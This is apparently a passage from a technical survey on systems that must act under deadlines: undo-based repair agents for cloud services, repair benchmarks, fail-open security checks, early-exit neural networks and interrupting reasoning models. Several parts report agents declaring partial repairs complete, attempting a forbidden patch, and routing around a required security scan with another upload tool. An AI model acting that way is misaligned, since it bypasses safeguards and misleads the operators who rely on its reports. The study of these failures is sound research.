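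Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, turned undo into a safety rule for agents that repair cloud services. STRATUS measures how bad the situation is with a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × lost capacity

Before a repair, STRATUS records the state of the system. It then runs at most 20 commands and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the changes; otherwise it undoes them all. In one example, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the changes. In another, a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, so STRATUS undoes the changes and the severity returns to 15.

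Chen and colleagues call this rule transactional no-regression. Since every transaction ends no worse than it began, the severity between transactions never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS therefore rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Its designers acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for an application's own data and effects on outside systems.

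The severity measure also has to cover the right harms. In the shop example, it would count the failed orders but not the intruder's connection, so restoring the stolen account would look like an improvement.

The rule does not protect a system that stops in the middle of a transaction. The severity could then be 18 or 30, and customers would notice. The agent should start a step only if, even in the worst case, it will have time afterwards to finish or undo the whole transaction. Suppose each step in the first table takes up to 20 seconds and each undo up to 10, with a cut-off after 80 seconds. The first step takes 5 seconds and the next two take 20 each, which leaves 35. The last two steps could take 40, so the agent can't be sure of finishing. Trying the fourth step and then undoing all four could take 60. The agent therefore has to undo the first three steps now, which could take 30.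 A separate program should do this, so that the steps can still be undone if the agent has crashed.

AIOpsLab and ITBench are collections of simulated cloud failures. Using GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 AIOpsLab problems (69%), while the next best agent repaired 46%. On ITBench, STRATUS repaired 9 of 18 (50%), while the benchmark's own agent repaired 9%. Most of the AIOpsLab repairs depended on undo. STRATUS repaired two problems with a single attempt and three with repeated attempts but no undo.

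The ITBench result is weaker than it looks because restarting the failed programs could solve eight of the problems, and a restart would not fix a lasting fault. STRATUS was also slow, averaging 13.5 minutes on AIOpsLab and almost 29 on ITBench.

### Repair rates and repair times in 2026

Newer models do better on the old problems. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) ran STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which repaired 83% of 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench. It repaired 78.5% of all 90 SREGym problems, but only 61% when unrelated minor faults occurred at the same time.

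Two later benchmarks are harder. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) checks that a repair survives a restart and that the agent has changed nothing it shouldn't have. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects about 60 overlapping faults in an hour. It calls the agent every two minutes and cuts it off after 110 seconds, while the faults continue.

| Benchmark | Time allowed | Best repair rate | Time taken |
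|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | 30 minutes | 78.5% | 6 to 22 minutes on average, counting time-outs as 30 |
| Incident-Arena | 60 minutes | 64.3% | 3.3 minutes (median) to the first correct action |
| SRE-Marathon | 4 to 12 minutes, until the fault ends | 2.4% | 7 to 13 minutes (medians for successful repairs) |

In SRE-Marathon, a fixed-rule program with no language model achieved the 2.4%. The best agents with a language model reached 2.3%, but they ran on two fairly cheap models, so stronger ones might do better. The load is also deliberately extreme. One agent resolved no faults from start to finish in the full test, but resolved 16.7% in shorter runs with five faults. Still, some agents did more harm than good. With one of the two models, an agent that made a single plan per turn raised disruption to users to 150% of what it would have been without an agent. That agent would fail the value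 clause from the requirements section if the fallback were to do nothing.

In one SRE-Marathon run, a service had received a bad software version. The agent found the right service but tried two useless configuration changes and a forbidden patch before rolling back to the previous version. It did so two minutes before the fault ended, which was too late to help. In another run with the same kind of fault, a different agent rolled back within three minutes, and the service recovered. When a recent change is the likely cause, rolling it back is a good first step because a rollback is quick and usually easy to undo.

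Incident-Arena reports that, on tasks with several faults, agents passed 53% of the time when they carried out the whole reference repair and 2.5% of the time when they carried out only part of it. The agents had declared 549 of the 595 partial repairs complete, so most were not cut off. Of all 3,000 runs, 325 reached the time or step limit, and only eight of those had repaired the system. The agents had no clock, which makes it harder to plan for a limit.

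More time would not prevent every failure. The agent carried out every correct action in 1,638 runs, but 672 of them still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting it had already corrected. After making a repair, an agent should therefore leave it alone and watch the service under normal traffic.

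These are all simulations. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) says the evidence for practices such as rollback in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Human experts are probably still the better fallback for difficult repairs. Fu and colleagues cite a database benchmark on which people safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%.

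### When a security check times out

Many services run a security check before they let a request or a file through. If the check doesn't finish in time, a system that fails open lets it through unchecked, and one that fails closed blocks it.

The choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose admitting a malicious request does 5,000 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate one. Failing closed is then better if more than about one in 5,000 of the requests whose check timed out is malicious. This share may be much higher than the share among all requests, because an attacker can make the check time out by overloading it.

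The credit agency Equifax had a device for inspecting encrypted traffic, but the device's security certificate had expired, and traffic passed uninspected for 19 months, according to a 2018 US House committee report. Attackers spent 76 days in the network in 2017 and took data on about 148 million people. Staff noticed suspicious traffic as soon as they renewed the certificate.

Google Cloud had the opposite problem on 12 June 2025. Software that checks customers' requests against policies and quotas crashed around the world after reading a policy with blank fields. Requests failed because the check was unavailable, and the worst-hit region took more than two and a half hours to recover. In its incident report, Google promised to redesign the software to fail open. Neither check timed out, but a check that is too slow has the same effect as one that isn't running.

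A designer can choose separately for each check whether it fails open or closed. A quota check can usually fail open, since the worst result is some excess use. A check on who may read medical records should fail closed. A file upload can wait in quarantine until the scanner works again, which only delays the upload.

An agent can also make a system fail open without anyone choosing that behaviour. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to scan a report before uploading it. If the scanner is down, the agent may find another scanner, or use another upload tool and skip the scan. Both routes complete the user's task, so the upload service itself should refuse files without proof of a scan.

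### Isolating a machine or leaving it running

When a machine may be under an intruder's control, a security team can isolate it by cutting its network connections, apart from one for investigators. This is safer than switching it off, which destroys the evidence in its memory. Isolating a clean machine interrupts useful work, but leaving a compromised one connected could let the intruder spread.

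On 30 November 2013, security software at the retailer Target raised alarms about malware, before card data began to leave the network. According to press reports cited by US Senate staff, the software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had turned that function off. Nobody acted on the alarms in time, and the attackers took about 40 million card numbers.

In May 2021, after ransomware hit its business computers, Colonial Pipeline shut down its whole fuel pipeline within about an hour, in case the attack spread to the control systems. Investigators later found no evidence that it had. The pipeline was closed for five days, and petrol stations in the south-eastern United States ran out of fuel. The decision was defensible given what the company knew, but disconnecting only the business network would have caused much less disruption if the company could have relied on that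 to contain the attack.

The deadline for isolating a compromised machine is the moment the intruder reaches a second one. CyberScoop (2026) reports that financially motivated attackers took an average of 29 minutes to do this in 2025, according to the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) gives the fastest time as 27 seconds. Intruders can also steal data before they spread. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) reports one intrusion in which the theft began within four minutes.

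Kutscher gives an even shorter figure for 2025, a median of 22 seconds between one group of attackers getting in and handing over access to a second, down from more than eight hours in 2022. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such handovers appeared in only 9% of the investigations, so 22 seconds is not a general deadline. The time is so short partly because the first group often installs the second group's malware itself.

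If detection takes 10 minutes and isolation takes one, an average attack leaves 18 minutes to decide, and the fastest leaves none. The repair agents in SREGym needed 6 to 22 minutes. An agent that took as long to investigate an intrusion would often be too late, although that is a different task from repairing a service.

A preset rule should therefore isolate an ordinary office computer as soon as a serious alarm sounds. The agent can investigate afterwards and reconnect the computer if it is clean. If an intruder who spreads does 200 points of harm and isolating a clean computer does 5, isolation is worthwhile when the probability of compromise is above 2.4%. Isolating a clean server that a hospital depends on might do 100 points of harm, which raises the threshold to 33%. For such a server, the rule could start with a narrower step, such as blocking its connections to the internet while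 leaving those to the wards, and give a person a few minutes to decide whether to cut the rest.

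## Training perception models to give usable early answers

The network that labels what a car's cameras pick up has a fraction of a second to produce an answer. Early exits let it produce one before all its layers have run. For example, a 50-layer network with an exit after every tenth layer has a label available soon after the tenth layer.

*A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) explains that early exits were originally meant to save computation. The first few layers often extract enough information to label an easy image with confidence, so the network can stop there. A cut-off, however, stops the network wherever it is, even if the confidence at its latest exit is low. Most research on early exits covers networks that stop only when their confidence is high, and those error rates don't apply to forced stops.

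### How much each exit should count in training

Training usually adjusts all the exits together by minimising a weighted sum of their losses. For one image, the sum is

loss = −(w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + … + w_M ln p_M)

where p₁ is the probability that the first exit gives to the correct label, w₁ is that exit's weight, and M is the number of exits. Most designers give every exit the same weight.

*Impatient DNNs* (Amthor, Rodner and Denzler, 2016) instead derives the weights from how likely the cut-off is to come at different times. An exit's weight is the probability that the cut-off comes after that exit is ready and before the next one is. Suppose the exits are ready at 20, 40 and 80 milliseconds. If 10% of cut-offs come between 20 and 40 milliseconds, 30% between 40 and 80, and the rest later, the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. An image whose correct label gets probabilities of 0.5, 0.7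 and 0.9 from the three exits then contributes a loss of 0.24. With equal weights it would contribute 0.39, and training would do more to improve the first exit, which this system rarely uses.

Amthor and colleagues compared joint training with separate classifiers attached to a network trained in the usual way. On photographs of indoor scenes, joint training with suitable weights improved expected accuracy by almost 10% when short time budgets were likely. When nearly all the weight was on the last exits, the separate classifiers did slightly better.

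The derivation assumes that the available time does not depend on the image. That is reasonable if cut-offs come from a busy processor, but a car has less time when it is going fast, and fast roads look different from slow ones. The general form of the method allows for this dependence, so a designer could give the early exits more weight on images from fast roads. The method does not cover cut-offs before the first exit, because training can't improve an answer that doesn't exist, so the system's fallback has to handle those.

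### How exits interfere with one another

An early layer in such a network has to support a label immediately and also pass on detail that later layers will need. Lee and Shin (2018) explain in *Anytime Neural Prediction via Slicing Networks Vertically* that a shallow exit can't capture the high-level features that a good label depends on, and that forcing the middle layers to produce labels can make the final answer worse.

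The conflict is visible in the gradients, which show how each exit's loss changes with the shared parameters. Training takes a small step against the sum of the gradients. With two shared parameters, for example, the gradient might be (1, 0) for the early exit and (−1, 2) for the late one. The sum is (0, 2), so the step changes only the second parameter and the early exit doesn't improve.

Wan, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *Orthogonalized SGD and Nested Architectures for Anytime Neural Networks*, remove the part of the late gradient that lies along the early one. The late gradient becomes (0, 2) and the sum becomes (1, 2). The early exit then improves as fast as it would alone, while the late exit improves about a quarter less than before. The method therefore gives priority to early answers, and Wan and colleagues report that it made anytime networks significantly more accurate.

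Another remedy, from Lee and Shin, is to keep every sub-network at full depth but make the first ones thin, so the first answer comes from a narrow slice of every layer and later answers come from wider slices. In their first version, each sub-network had to start from scratch. In the second, each slice depends only on itself and narrower ones, so each answer can reuse the computation done for the previous one. At equal accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the second version's sub-networks needed up to 43% less computation than MSDNet, then the leading early-exit network.

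Wan and colleagues also nest small networks inside larger ones, doubling the size at each stage. In one design, the odd-numbered layers form the first network, and the even-numbered layers join them for the second. This resembles running a contract algorithm for 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of time, except that the larger network reuses the smaller one's computations. If each stage doubles the total running time, the last finished answer used at least half of the elapsed time, compared with at least a quarter for the contract algorithm.

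A thin or shallow network can also give a less specific answer. Lee and Shin trained a network on labels at several levels, such as "albatross", "seabird" and "bird", and let the smaller sub-networks use the broader ones. On a set of bird photographs, this raised the accuracy of the worst sub-network from 31.2% to 47.5%. The broader labels made the task easier, so the improvement is unsurprising, but a correct broad label is a better early answer than the wrong species.

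### Images that a network gets right and then wrong

*Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity* (Jazbec, Allingham and colleagues, 2023) showed that average accuracy can improve at each exit while predictions for some images get worse. The paper examined MSDNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy rose at every exit, but for about 25% of the test images, the probability of the true class fell by at least 0.5 at some point. For about 30%, the network gave the right label at one exit and a wrong one later.

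For one image, the true class had a probability of about 75% at the second exit, almost zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and almost zero again at the last. A cut-off at the sixth exit would have given the right answer, but the network was wrong when it finished. Average accuracy does not show such losses because gains outnumber them. If an exit corrects 15 images in 100 and spoils 10, accuracy still rises by five percentage points.

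The network therefore lacks conditional monotonicity. Keeping the best answer so far would help, but a classifier can't score its own answers, so Jazbec and colleagues use confidence instead. Their caching method replaces the stored answer only when a new exit is more confident.

Their second method multiplies the outputs of successive exits. Each exit first gives every class a score, which can be negative. The combined probability of class y after m exits is

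p_m(y) = (1/Z) × max(s₁(y), 0)^(w₁) × … × max(s_m(y), 0)^(w_m)

where s₁(y) is the first exit's score for y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Later exits get larger weights because they are usually more accurate. A class with a negative score at any exit has a probability of zero from then on.

### A three-class example

Suppose a camera records a pedestrian, and the network has to classify the image as "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "post". To keep the arithmetic simple, all weights are 1.

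| | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at exit 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Combined probability | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| Scores at exit 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Combined probability | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Scores at exit 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Combined probability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The probability of "pedestrian" rises at every exit. "Post" has a positive score again at exit 3, but exit 2 has already ruled it out.

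Suppose the pedestrian is partly hidden, and exit 1 gives "pedestrian" a score of −1 instead of 2, while the other scores stay the same. "Pedestrian" drops out immediately and "post" drops out at exit 2, which leaves "cyclist" at 100%. Exit 3 on its own favours "pedestrian" by 4 to 1, but the product still gives "cyclist" 100%.

Caching leads to the same error here. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, exit 1 assigns 87% to "cyclist" and exit 3 assigns 84% to "pedestrian", so the stored answer never changes. Both methods protect an early answer from later mistakes but have no way to check whether that answer is correct.

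A designer could set a minimum score for a dangerous class so that the product never rules it out, though this variant is untested. If the score for "pedestrian" cannot fall below 0.1, its probability in the second example is 2% after the first exit, 5% after the second and 17% after the third. "Cyclist" is still the most probable class, but a planner that weights probabilities by harm would now allow for a pedestrian.

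### What the two methods gain and lose

Jazbec and colleagues published figures that divide the test images into three groups:

| | Right at some exit and every later one | Right at one exit, wrong at a later one | Wrong at every exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, latest exit | 58.2% | 29.2% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-100, caching | 72.2% | 9.2% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-100, product | 70.8% | 12.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet, latest exit | 64.5% | 15.1% | 20.4% |
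| ImageNet, caching | 68.9% | 5.5% | 25.6% |
| ImageNet, product | 69.4% | 6.5% | 24.1% |

Both methods greatly reduced the number of right answers that became wrong at later exits. They also increased the share of images that were wrong at every exit, because they lock in early mistakes. Average accuracy hardly changed, and on CIFAR-100 the product improved it. The product was better than caching at keeping the probability of the true class from falling. On ImageNet, that probability did not fall by more than 0.01 for any test image.

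The product works best with many classes. Jazbec and colleagues recommend caching when there are fewer than five, so a real three-class system should probably use caching. If successive exits together rule out every class, the method uses the current exit's ordinary output and loses monotonicity. Engineers can add the product to an existing network with about three lines of code, but its early probabilities are then too low, so a system with a confidence threshold would use its fallback more often than necessary.

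A stricter version counts only whether each score is above a threshold. The classes that no exit has ruled out share the probability equally, and their number can only shrink, so the true class's probability never falls unless an exit rules that class out. But the network then has to choose among the remaining classes at random, which makes it much less accurate.

More recent work builds stability into training. *UniExit*, the 2026 system for early exits on small devices, trains its image classifiers with a weighted loss and a penalty for losing confidence between exits. This is meant to reduce falls in confidence and changes of label, but it can't rule out either on a new image.

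### AnytimeYOLO: early exits for object detection

An object detector has to find an unknown number of objects and draw a box around each. *You Only Look Once at Anytime (AnytimeYOLO)* adds early exits to YOLOv9, which belongs to a widely used family of fast detectors. The network works at three image resolutions to find both large and small objects, and each exit needs an output from all three. In the standard design, the first complete exit comes after about a third of the network. A "transposed" version processes the three resolutions side by side, so the first exit comes after about a tenth of the running time.

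A single accuracy figure can't describe a detector that may stop at any moment, so the study defines anytime quality as an average over time:

Q = average over images of (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ q(t) w(t) dt

Here q(t) is the quality of the answer available at time t, T is the time when the answer stops changing, and w(t) gives more weight to times when a cut-off is likely. If a detector has a quality of 30 from 2 milliseconds, 50 from 4 and 60 from 8, its anytime quality over 10 milliseconds, with equal weights, is (2 × 0 + 2 × 30 + 4 × 50 + 2 × 60) / 10 = 38. An ordinary detector that produces nothing until the tenth millisecond scores zero, however good its final answer is.

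The main tests measured average precision from 0 to 100, counting a box as correct if it overlapped the true one closely enough. These are the results for versions with 15 partial outputs, which combine in threes to form exits:

| | Anytime quality | Final quality | Final quality without early exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, standard | 47.1 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| Medium, transposed | 46.3 | 65.7 | 66.5 |
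| Tiny, standard | 34.8 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| Tiny, transposed | 36.1 | 47.0 | 49.4 |

Adding early exits lowered the final quality of the medium standard network by only 0.3 points but that of the tiny one by 1.5, perhaps because a small network has less capacity to share among its exits. The transposed design gave better early answers and worse final ones in both sizes, but it improved anytime quality only in the tiny network. Running three ordinary YOLO networks of increasing size one after another was a poor alternative to AnytimeYOLO, which reached the same quality in half the time with large batches of images.

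The table assumes soft anytime inference, in which the detector computes an output only after the stop signal. The medium network takes about 1.4 milliseconds to do this on the data-centre GPU in the study.

Making a network interruptible also slows it down on GPUs, which can't cancel work already in their queue. The software has to submit the network in pieces and check for a stop signal between them. For the tiny network, this added about 3% to the running time with the TorchScript software but 82% with TensorRT, which normally gains speed by optimising the network as a whole. With TensorRT, an uninterruptible network would have finished by the time the interruptible one was 55% of the way through, so early exits are worthwhile only if many cut-offs come before an ordinary network could finish. Computing three exits in advance, so that an answer is ready immediately, made TensorRT about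 2.6 times slower.

The study's definition requires quality to improve only on average, so a detector that meets it could still find a pedestrian at one exit and miss them at the next. An early list of objects also tends to be incomplete, as in the study's example images, where the detector finds more objects the longer it runs. An early list therefore needs the "partial" label from the requirements section.

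### Prediction sets that only get smaller

An early exit can indicate uncertainty by returning several labels instead of one. These labels form a prediction set, which on average contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. To build one, engineers run the network on calibration images with known labels and find the probability threshold that 95% of the true labels reach, with a small correction for the sample size. For a new image, the set contains every label that reaches the threshold. A car that receives the set {pedestrian, cyclist} can choose a path that is safe for both.

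Jazbec, Forré and colleagues (2023), in *Early-Exit Neural Networks with Nested Prediction Sets*, found that when a separate prediction set is built at each exit, a label excluded at one exit can reappear at a later one. If the planner has started planning for {cyclist, post} and the next exit gives {pedestrian, cyclist}, the plan may no longer be safe.

Keeping only the labels that every exit so far has accepted prevents this, but the errors add up. If each of five exits misses the true label for a different 5% of images, the combined set contains the true label for only 75% of images. Real exits tend to fail on the same images, so the drop is usually smaller, but the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

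Jazbec and colleagues instead use a statistical method for monitoring data as it arrives. At each exit, the network produces a range of plausible probabilities for every label instead of a single figure. The method then computes

R(y) = product over exits of (average probability of y / probability of y in one random draw)

and permanently removes label y once R(y) exceeds 20. For the true label, R has an average value of 1 at every exit. A quantity like this that is never negative has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever exceeding 20, so the true label stays in the set at all exits with a probability of at least 95%.

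The proof has a catch, because the random draws should come from a model that has already learned the true label of the new image. Nobody has that label, so in practice the draws come from the model as it is. The chance of losing the true label is then at most

0.05 + √(1 − e^(−D))

where D measures how much learning the label would have changed the model, summed over the exits. If D is 0.0001, the limit is 6%. If D is 0.01, it is already 15%. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it is strongest for familiar images and models with plenty of training data.

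On CIFAR and ImageNet, the sets never readmitted a label and still contained the true label at a high rate. They were up to about twice as large as ordinary sets, so a car using them would have to be more cautious. But a path that is safe for every label in an early set remains safe for every later set. Gruber and Althoff's coarse safety check for cars has the same advantage.

For data unlike the training data, the sets tend to shrink until they are empty, which the system can treat as a warning. But the sets become small before they become empty, and a small set normally means high confidence. If the cut-off comes while a set is small but not yet empty, the system gets a confident answer instead of a warning. Jazbec and colleagues also found intervals that were too narrow in gaps between regions of training data, where variation in the model's predictions was a partial warning sign.

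### Setting a limit on errors from early exits

For voluntary exits, a designer can limit how many errors the network makes by stopping early. The network stops at the first exit whose confidence reaches a threshold λ. A low threshold saves more time but causes more errors. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, choose it with a method called risk control. They define the risk as

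R(λ) = average of (loss with early exits − loss of the full network)

and select the lowest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ ε

where R̂(λ) is the risk measured on n calibration images, B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the chosen limit.

Suppose there are 100 calibration images, each extra error counts as 1, and the limit is 5%. A threshold of 0.6 causes 9 more errors than the full network, 0.7 causes 6, 0.8 causes 4 and 0.9 causes 1. The left side of the formula is 0.0495 for 4 extra errors and 0.0594 for 5, so at most 4 are allowed and the lowest acceptable threshold is 0.8. With 1,000 images, the formula would allow 49 extra errors, which is close to 5%.

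This version keeps the risk below the limit on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter version gives a 90% probability that the risk is below the limit for the particular set the engineers have. On ImageNet, with a 5% limit and 100 calibration images, the first version evaluated about 61% fewer layers than the full network and the stricter one about 46% fewer, averaged over four networks. When the network had to label every pixel in street scenes, the stricter version saved about a third at a 5% limit and at most 10% at a 1% limit.

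The method requires accuracy to improve with depth only on average, so it works for networks that lack conditional monotonicity. But the limit covers only errors caused by exiting early, so if the full network is wrong on 20% of images, the early-exit version may be wrong on 25%.

The limit also applies only to the average over all images. If 10% of the images show night scenes, early exits could cause 41% more errors at night and 1% more by day and still satisfy a 5% limit. *ReCIRC* (2026) reduces this problem by estimating how the risk varies from one input to another. Its guarantee on the average holds even if these estimates are poor. Good estimates also bring the risk on each input closer to the limit, but only approximately, so a designer should still measure night scenes separately.

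### When conditions change

These guarantees assume that the system will receive the same kind of data in use as it did in calibration. If engineers choose a threshold using data from dry roads, the guarantee does not apply in snow. Newer applications of risk control make similar assumptions. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) applies it to language models whose input contains misleading material, and still requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration data. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) similarly uses a labelled validation set to decide when a reasoning model should stop.

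Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, adjust the threshold while the system runs. Their software tries several thresholds and gradually favours the one with the highest reward, which is

confidence × estimated reliability − cost of the layers used

The true label isn't available during use, so a small extra network estimates how reliable each exit's confidence is. Across language and vision tasks, the method made models 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast and reduced performance by less than 2%. But engineers train this network in advance, so its estimates may also be wrong on unfamiliar data. Trying out thresholds is also riskier in a car than in a captioning program.

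*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) argues that even perfectly calibrated confidence is not enough to decide when to exit, because it does not reflect how well later exits could do. The ideal rule is to stop if the current answer is right or if no later answer would be. That rule treats all later exits alike, so the network may continue in order to reach a right answer at the last exit, even if the deadline cuts it off before then.

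### Why a voluntary threshold does not cover a forced stop

*Fast yet Safe* distinguishes voluntary exits from exits that the environment forces. The images still in the network at a cut-off are those on which no exit has been confident enough, so they are harder than average. Suppose 700 of 1,000 images reach the confidence threshold before the cut-off, and exiting early causes 10 extra errors among them. The other 300 have to use an answer below the threshold, which causes another 90. The extra error rate is then 10%, twice the limit that the engineers set. An attacker can make this worse with inputs that keep confidence low (see the section on testing).

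Software can reduce the number of forced stops by planning for the deadline. UniExit continues to the next exit only if

time used + predicted time to the next exit + safety margin ≤ time limit

and otherwise returns the current exit's answer. The prediction has to follow the state of the hardware. In UniExit's tests, four earlier early-exit methods met most of their deadlines while the processor ran at a fixed speed, but missed many more when the speed varied. UniExit chooses exits by time and not by confidence, so a limit calibrated for confident exits doesn't apply to it either.

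Engineers can instead calibrate the rule the system follows at the cut-off, such as "use the latest answer if its confidence is at least λ, otherwise use the fallback". If the loss is 1 when the system acts on a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, raising λ never increases the loss, so the formula for choosing the threshold still works. With 100 calibration cases and a 5% limit, the system may act on a wrong answer in at most four of them.

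The calibration cases have to include realistic cut-offs. Engineers should replay each recorded scene with its own computing delays and deadline, because a crowded scene may both slow the network and be harder to label. They should also check how often the rule uses the fallback, since a threshold of 1 would meet almost any error limit by using the fallback almost every time.

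## How reasoning language models behave when stopped early

Software can stop a reasoning language model after any token of its reasoning trace, even though the model lacks the built-in exits of the perception networks in the previous section. The usual method is to insert the marker that normally closes the trace, so that the model has to write its final answer from the reasoning it has produced so far. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues described this method in 2025 as budget forcing, with a fixed limit on tokens or steps. It works equally well when the deadline isn't set in advance. The software can also write the beginning of the answer, such as "Priority level:", so that the next token has to be part of the answer itself.

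The software can also ask the model to hurry, by adding a sentence such as "Please answer faster" and letting it continue. The model may then shorten its reasoning, end it at once or continue as before. Because the request doesn't limit how long the model takes, the system still needs a forced stop as a backup.

### Stopping at 10% to 90% of the trace

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested both kinds of interruption. Their main experiments used the open-weight models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The tasks were school-level word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500), a difficult American mathematics competition (AIME) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench). Each model first solved each problem without interruption. The researchers then cut its trace at points from 10% to 90% of its full length and had the model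 answer from there.

Accuracy mostly rose with the length of the trace, so on average the models behaved much like anytime algorithms. Magistral was an exception on the programming problems, where it did slightly better when stopped late than when allowed to finish. Individual answers can also get worse even as average accuracy rises, as with the medical exam questions in the triage section.

Stopping models at a percentage of their reasoning trace makes them easy to compare, but a real cut-off comes at a fixed time. If it comes after 3,000 tokens, a model has already finished a problem that needs 2,000 but is only 30% of the way through one that needs 10,000. Hard problems tend to need longer traces, so more of the reasoning is cut off. Wu and colleagues found similar trends when they cut at fixed token counts, but a designer should still plot accuracy against time on the system's own tasks.

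### Reasoning that moves into the answer

When models were forced to stop reasoning early on AIME or the programming problems, their final answers were sometimes up to ten times as long as usual. The models continued to reason in the answer after the trace was closed, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage.

Leakage can use up the time between the cut-off and the deadline by making the answer longer. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens a second and its answers are normally 200 tokens long, so a designer reserves two seconds for the answer. If leakage lengthens the answer to 2,000 tokens, only the first tenth will be written in time, probably without the conclusion. The usual charts of accuracy against reasoning tokens don't show this delay because they leave out the length of the answer. A performance profile for a reasoning model should therefore measure time up to the end of the answer.

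When the researchers also wrote the beginning of the answer, the models' answers to mathematics problems became shorter but less accurate. Evidently, some of the accuracy after an early stop had come from reasoning that leaked into the answers. Writing the beginning of the answer made little difference on programming problems, because the models often continued reasoning in code comments.

The smallest model in the study, Qwen3-1.7B, often gave its answer first and then explained it. Software can read the answer as soon as it is complete and ignore the rest. A system with a deadline should therefore request a short answer in a fixed format, with the part it needs at the beginning. Engineers then have to measure accuracy in that format, since an unrestricted answer may score better only because it contains more reasoning.

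Training or prompting a model to reason briefly doesn't necessarily prevent leakage. A method called Chain of Draft has the model write very short notes instead of full sentences. When Qwen3-8B used this method and was stopped 30% of the way through its notes, its answers were still 1.4 times as long as without an interruption on AIME, and 6.3 times as long on programming problems.

### Asking a model to hurry

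On the easier problems, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS wrote less when asked to hurry and stayed about as accurate, while Magistral's output hardly changed. On AIME and the programming problems, accuracy fell by up to 30%.

Most of this loss came from runs where the model abandoned its reasoning within a few tokens of the request and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this panic, and count it whenever the model closes its trace after using less than 1% of the space it has left. Panic was uncommon in some tests. Qwen3-8B panicked in 3.8% of AIME runs when the request came at 30% of the trace, and in 13.1% when it was using Chain of Draft.

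A model that stops this abruptly is in much the same position as one that software has forced to stop, except that it may have had plenty of time left. If the request comes ten seconds before the cut-off and the model closes its trace almost immediately, it wastes nearly all of that time. When the request came 90% of the way through the trace, however, some models wrote more than they would have without it, because they used tokens discussing it. On hard problems, it is probably better to let the model reason undisturbed until the cut-off and then force an answer.

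### Corrections that arrive too late

The facts may also change while the model is reasoning, as when a blood result arrives or an obstacle moves. To test this, Wu and colleagues altered the problems and sent the correct information partway through the model's reasoning. One programming problem first gave a range of scores starting at 0, and the correction changed the start to 1.

Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In roughly 80% of the errors, the model treated the correction as doubtful and kept working from the old facts, despite instructions to expect updates. GPT-OSS rarely did this.

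The researchers then followed each correction with a short passage, written as if by the model, saying the correction had been verified as coming from the user. This solved the problem on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on the harder tasks, though Qwen3 still did badly on programming. Software should add this passage only after checking where the correction came from, or forged corrections will also be marked as verified.

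The system can instead start again with the corrected facts, but on average this took more tokens than continuing. If there is no time for either near a deadline, the system should check the answer against the new facts before using it, as with a stored plan.

### Model size and the limits of the study

Larger models did not consistently handle interruptions better. Among Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, greater size clearly improved accuracy after a forced stop only on AIME, and it made no notable difference to how the models responded to a request to hurry. The two larger models used corrections properly, but the smallest did far worse than normal when given them, even on school-level problems. A designer who picks a very small model for its speed may therefore get one that can't take in new information.

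The study covers mainly open-weight models because commercial services don't let outsiders stop a model mid-reasoning and edit the trace. A test with GPT-5.4-Mini could only approximate this. Each run consisted of one question and one interruption, without tools, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if stopped halfway through changing a system. The researchers scored answers only as right or wrong, but in triage some wrong answers are far more dangerous than others.

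### Keeping track of time

An agent that managed its own time well would need fewer forced stops. But language models have no internal clock and can only infer the time from the text they receive. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested three recent agents on 222 tasks, including programming, web research and exam questions. They asked each agent to work on a task for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. In separate tests, they asked each agent to predict how long a task would take and to estimate afterwards how long it had taken.

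| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within 5% of the requested time | 63% | 39% | 4% |
| Ran over by more than 5% | 34% | 48% | 41% |
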